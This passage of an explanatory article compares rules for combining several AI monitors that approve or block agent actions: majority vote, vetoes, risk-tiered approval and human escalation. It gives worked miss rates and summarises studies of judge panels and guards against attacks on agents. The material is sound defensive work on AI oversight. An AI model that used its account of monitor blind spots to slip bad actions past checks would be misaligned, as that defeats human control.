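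To estimate how much this matters, take the usual 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and three monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions and block 5% of good ones. Now suppose that only one monitor, the specialist, can recognise two of the bad actions. The other two monitors treat these like good actions and block them only 5% of the time. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance that such an action runs is

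0.95² + 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 91%.

The table compares this rule with three others. In the last row, the specialist's field contains a tenth of the good actions and both of the bad actions that only the specialist can recognise.

| Rule | Missed bad actions | Blocked good actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three must approve | 2.05 | 72 |
| All three must approve | 0.19 | 1,425 |
| The specialist and at least one other must approve | 0.35 | 523 |
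| The specialist has a veto only in its own field, and two of three must approve everywhere | 0.42 | 118 |

Compared with the two-of-three rule, giving the specialist a veto in its own field blocks about 28 more good actions for each additional bad one it stops. Extending that to a mutual veto blocks about 5,600 more good actions for each additional bad one. So a monitor with knowledge that the others lack should usually have a veto over the actions to which that knowledge applies, but this doesn't mean that every monitor needs a veto over every action.

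The designer has to define the field in advance, and an ordinary program should decide which actions belong to it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) studies a related limit by comparing two kinds of AI reviewer, one that can replace any decision and one that can reject a decision only on specified grounds.

### A veto for irreversible actions and a majority for the rest

The rule can also depend on how much harm an action could do. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which covers robots controlled by language models, requires more approvals as the risk rises. One operator's approval may be enough to let a robot drive along a public corridor, while entering a restricted area may also require a supervisor's. Handling hazardous material may require several approvals from a larger group. The language model can't lower an action's risk class by describing the action differently.

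Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, including 5 of the 10 bad ones, and no monitor has special knowledge. If two of the three monitors must approve every action, they miss 0.14 irreversible bad actions on average and block 72 good actions, counting both reversible and irreversible ones. Requiring all three to approve irreversible actions reduces the average number of irreversible bad actions missed to 0.005 but raises the number of good actions blocked to 139. A mutual veto on every action would block 1,425 good actions.

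This depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the system mistakes one of the five irreversible bad actions for a reversible one, the average number of misses among the five rises from 0.005 to 0.032. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. It warns that crude categories block safe actions and that very detailed ones are hard to maintain. Treating unclear cases as irreversible is a sensible precaution.

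The designer should also ask whether the consequences of refusing can be reversed. If a veto lets an insurance policy lapse, for example, they may not be.

### Letting a lone objection call in a person

A lone objection can also pause an action until a person has reviewed it. If this applied only to irreversible actions, the person in the example would have to review 67 good actions instead of about 1,350. They would still see about 500 good actions for every bad one, but with so few cases, they would have time to read each one.

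For less serious actions, the pause can be short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user of a medium-risk action and allowing perhaps 30 seconds to cancel it, while irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The medium-risk action runs unless the user cancels it, so the short window offers little protection if the user is asleep.

The system also has to send the right cases to a person. *Parallax* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that can pass difficult decisions to a human. The researchers wrote 12 cases meant to be ambiguous enough for this, but only 4 reached the simulated human. Pausing automatically whenever the monitors disagree is probably safer than relying on one model to recognise its own uncertainty.

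In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026), AI juries review database queries written by other models, and a query can skip human review only if every juror approves it. A single objection therefore sends the query to a person, which takes some of that person's time but doesn't permanently block a good query. Small juries of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries than single judges while still passing many good ones, although the results depended heavily on which models were on the jury.

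To compare such rules, a designer needs to weigh mistakes against human work. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which studies AI systems that cite legal cases, scores each rule as

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews,

where k is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as costly as one wrong citation. The paper tries values of 1, 5 and 10, because the researchers knew of no measured value for legal research. A company can estimate its own k from what a review costs and what a mistake would cost.

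### How mixed rules have performed in tests

Most of the evidence comes from AI models that judge text, not actions. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on judging whether feedback on students' programs was valid. Most of the models recognised over 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected caught 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of valid feedback. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the same human-labelled data, so it may work less well elsewhere, and the models are old. Even so, the test shows that changing the voting rule has limits, since most of the invalid feedback drew fewer than four objections.

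*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how often a correct objector loses a vote. Three AI judges had to decide whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. When the evidence conflicted, the majority wrongly chose a side 18.7% of the time. In 13 of the 27 such errors with complete votes, two judges outvoted a third that had refused to choose a side. In the other 14, all three judges made the same mistake, so a veto would not have helped.

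Letting any one judge flag a conflict reduced these errors from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 78% to 67%. Giving confident judges more weight would probably not have helped many objectors win the vote, because the panel was almost as confident when it wrongly chose a side (0.90 on average) as when it chose correctly (0.93). Four newer models, tested individually, wrongly chose a side on 21% to 48% of the same claims. Xu relied on the dataset's labels and did not complete a planned human check of them.

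*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tested a rule that combines a veto with a majority vote. Three judges gave each point in a legal answer a colour label. A red label from any judge was final; otherwise, the majority decided. This rule scored highest overall of the four methods tested, at 0.852.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) simulated three parties that vote on changes to a rule they all use. When two votes were enough, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the other two. When the vote had to be unanimous and the data contained errors, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 cases. An independent tester resolved these conflicts by remeasuring the disputed cases before a veto could stand. But this remedy was bound to work because the simulation gave the tester the true answers, whereas a real tester would sometimes be wrong.

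Kachuee and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to real agents. Each of their guards can allow an action, return it to the agent with feedback, ask the user or block it, and the strictest verdict applies. An unsure guard can therefore ask the user instead of vetoing the action outright. Across three agent models, attacks succeeded 27% to 31% of the time without the guards and 4% to 9% with them, while the agents still did their ordinary tasks acceptably well. The researchers did not test a majority vote with the same guards, so the improvement may be due more to the guards than to the rule that combines their verdicts.

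A designer can easily compare a mutual veto with a majority vote by applying both rules to the verdicts recorded when the monitors were tested on known actions. The comparison is fair only if the monitors would judge the same way under either rule, so their instructions should not mention how many approvals an action needs.
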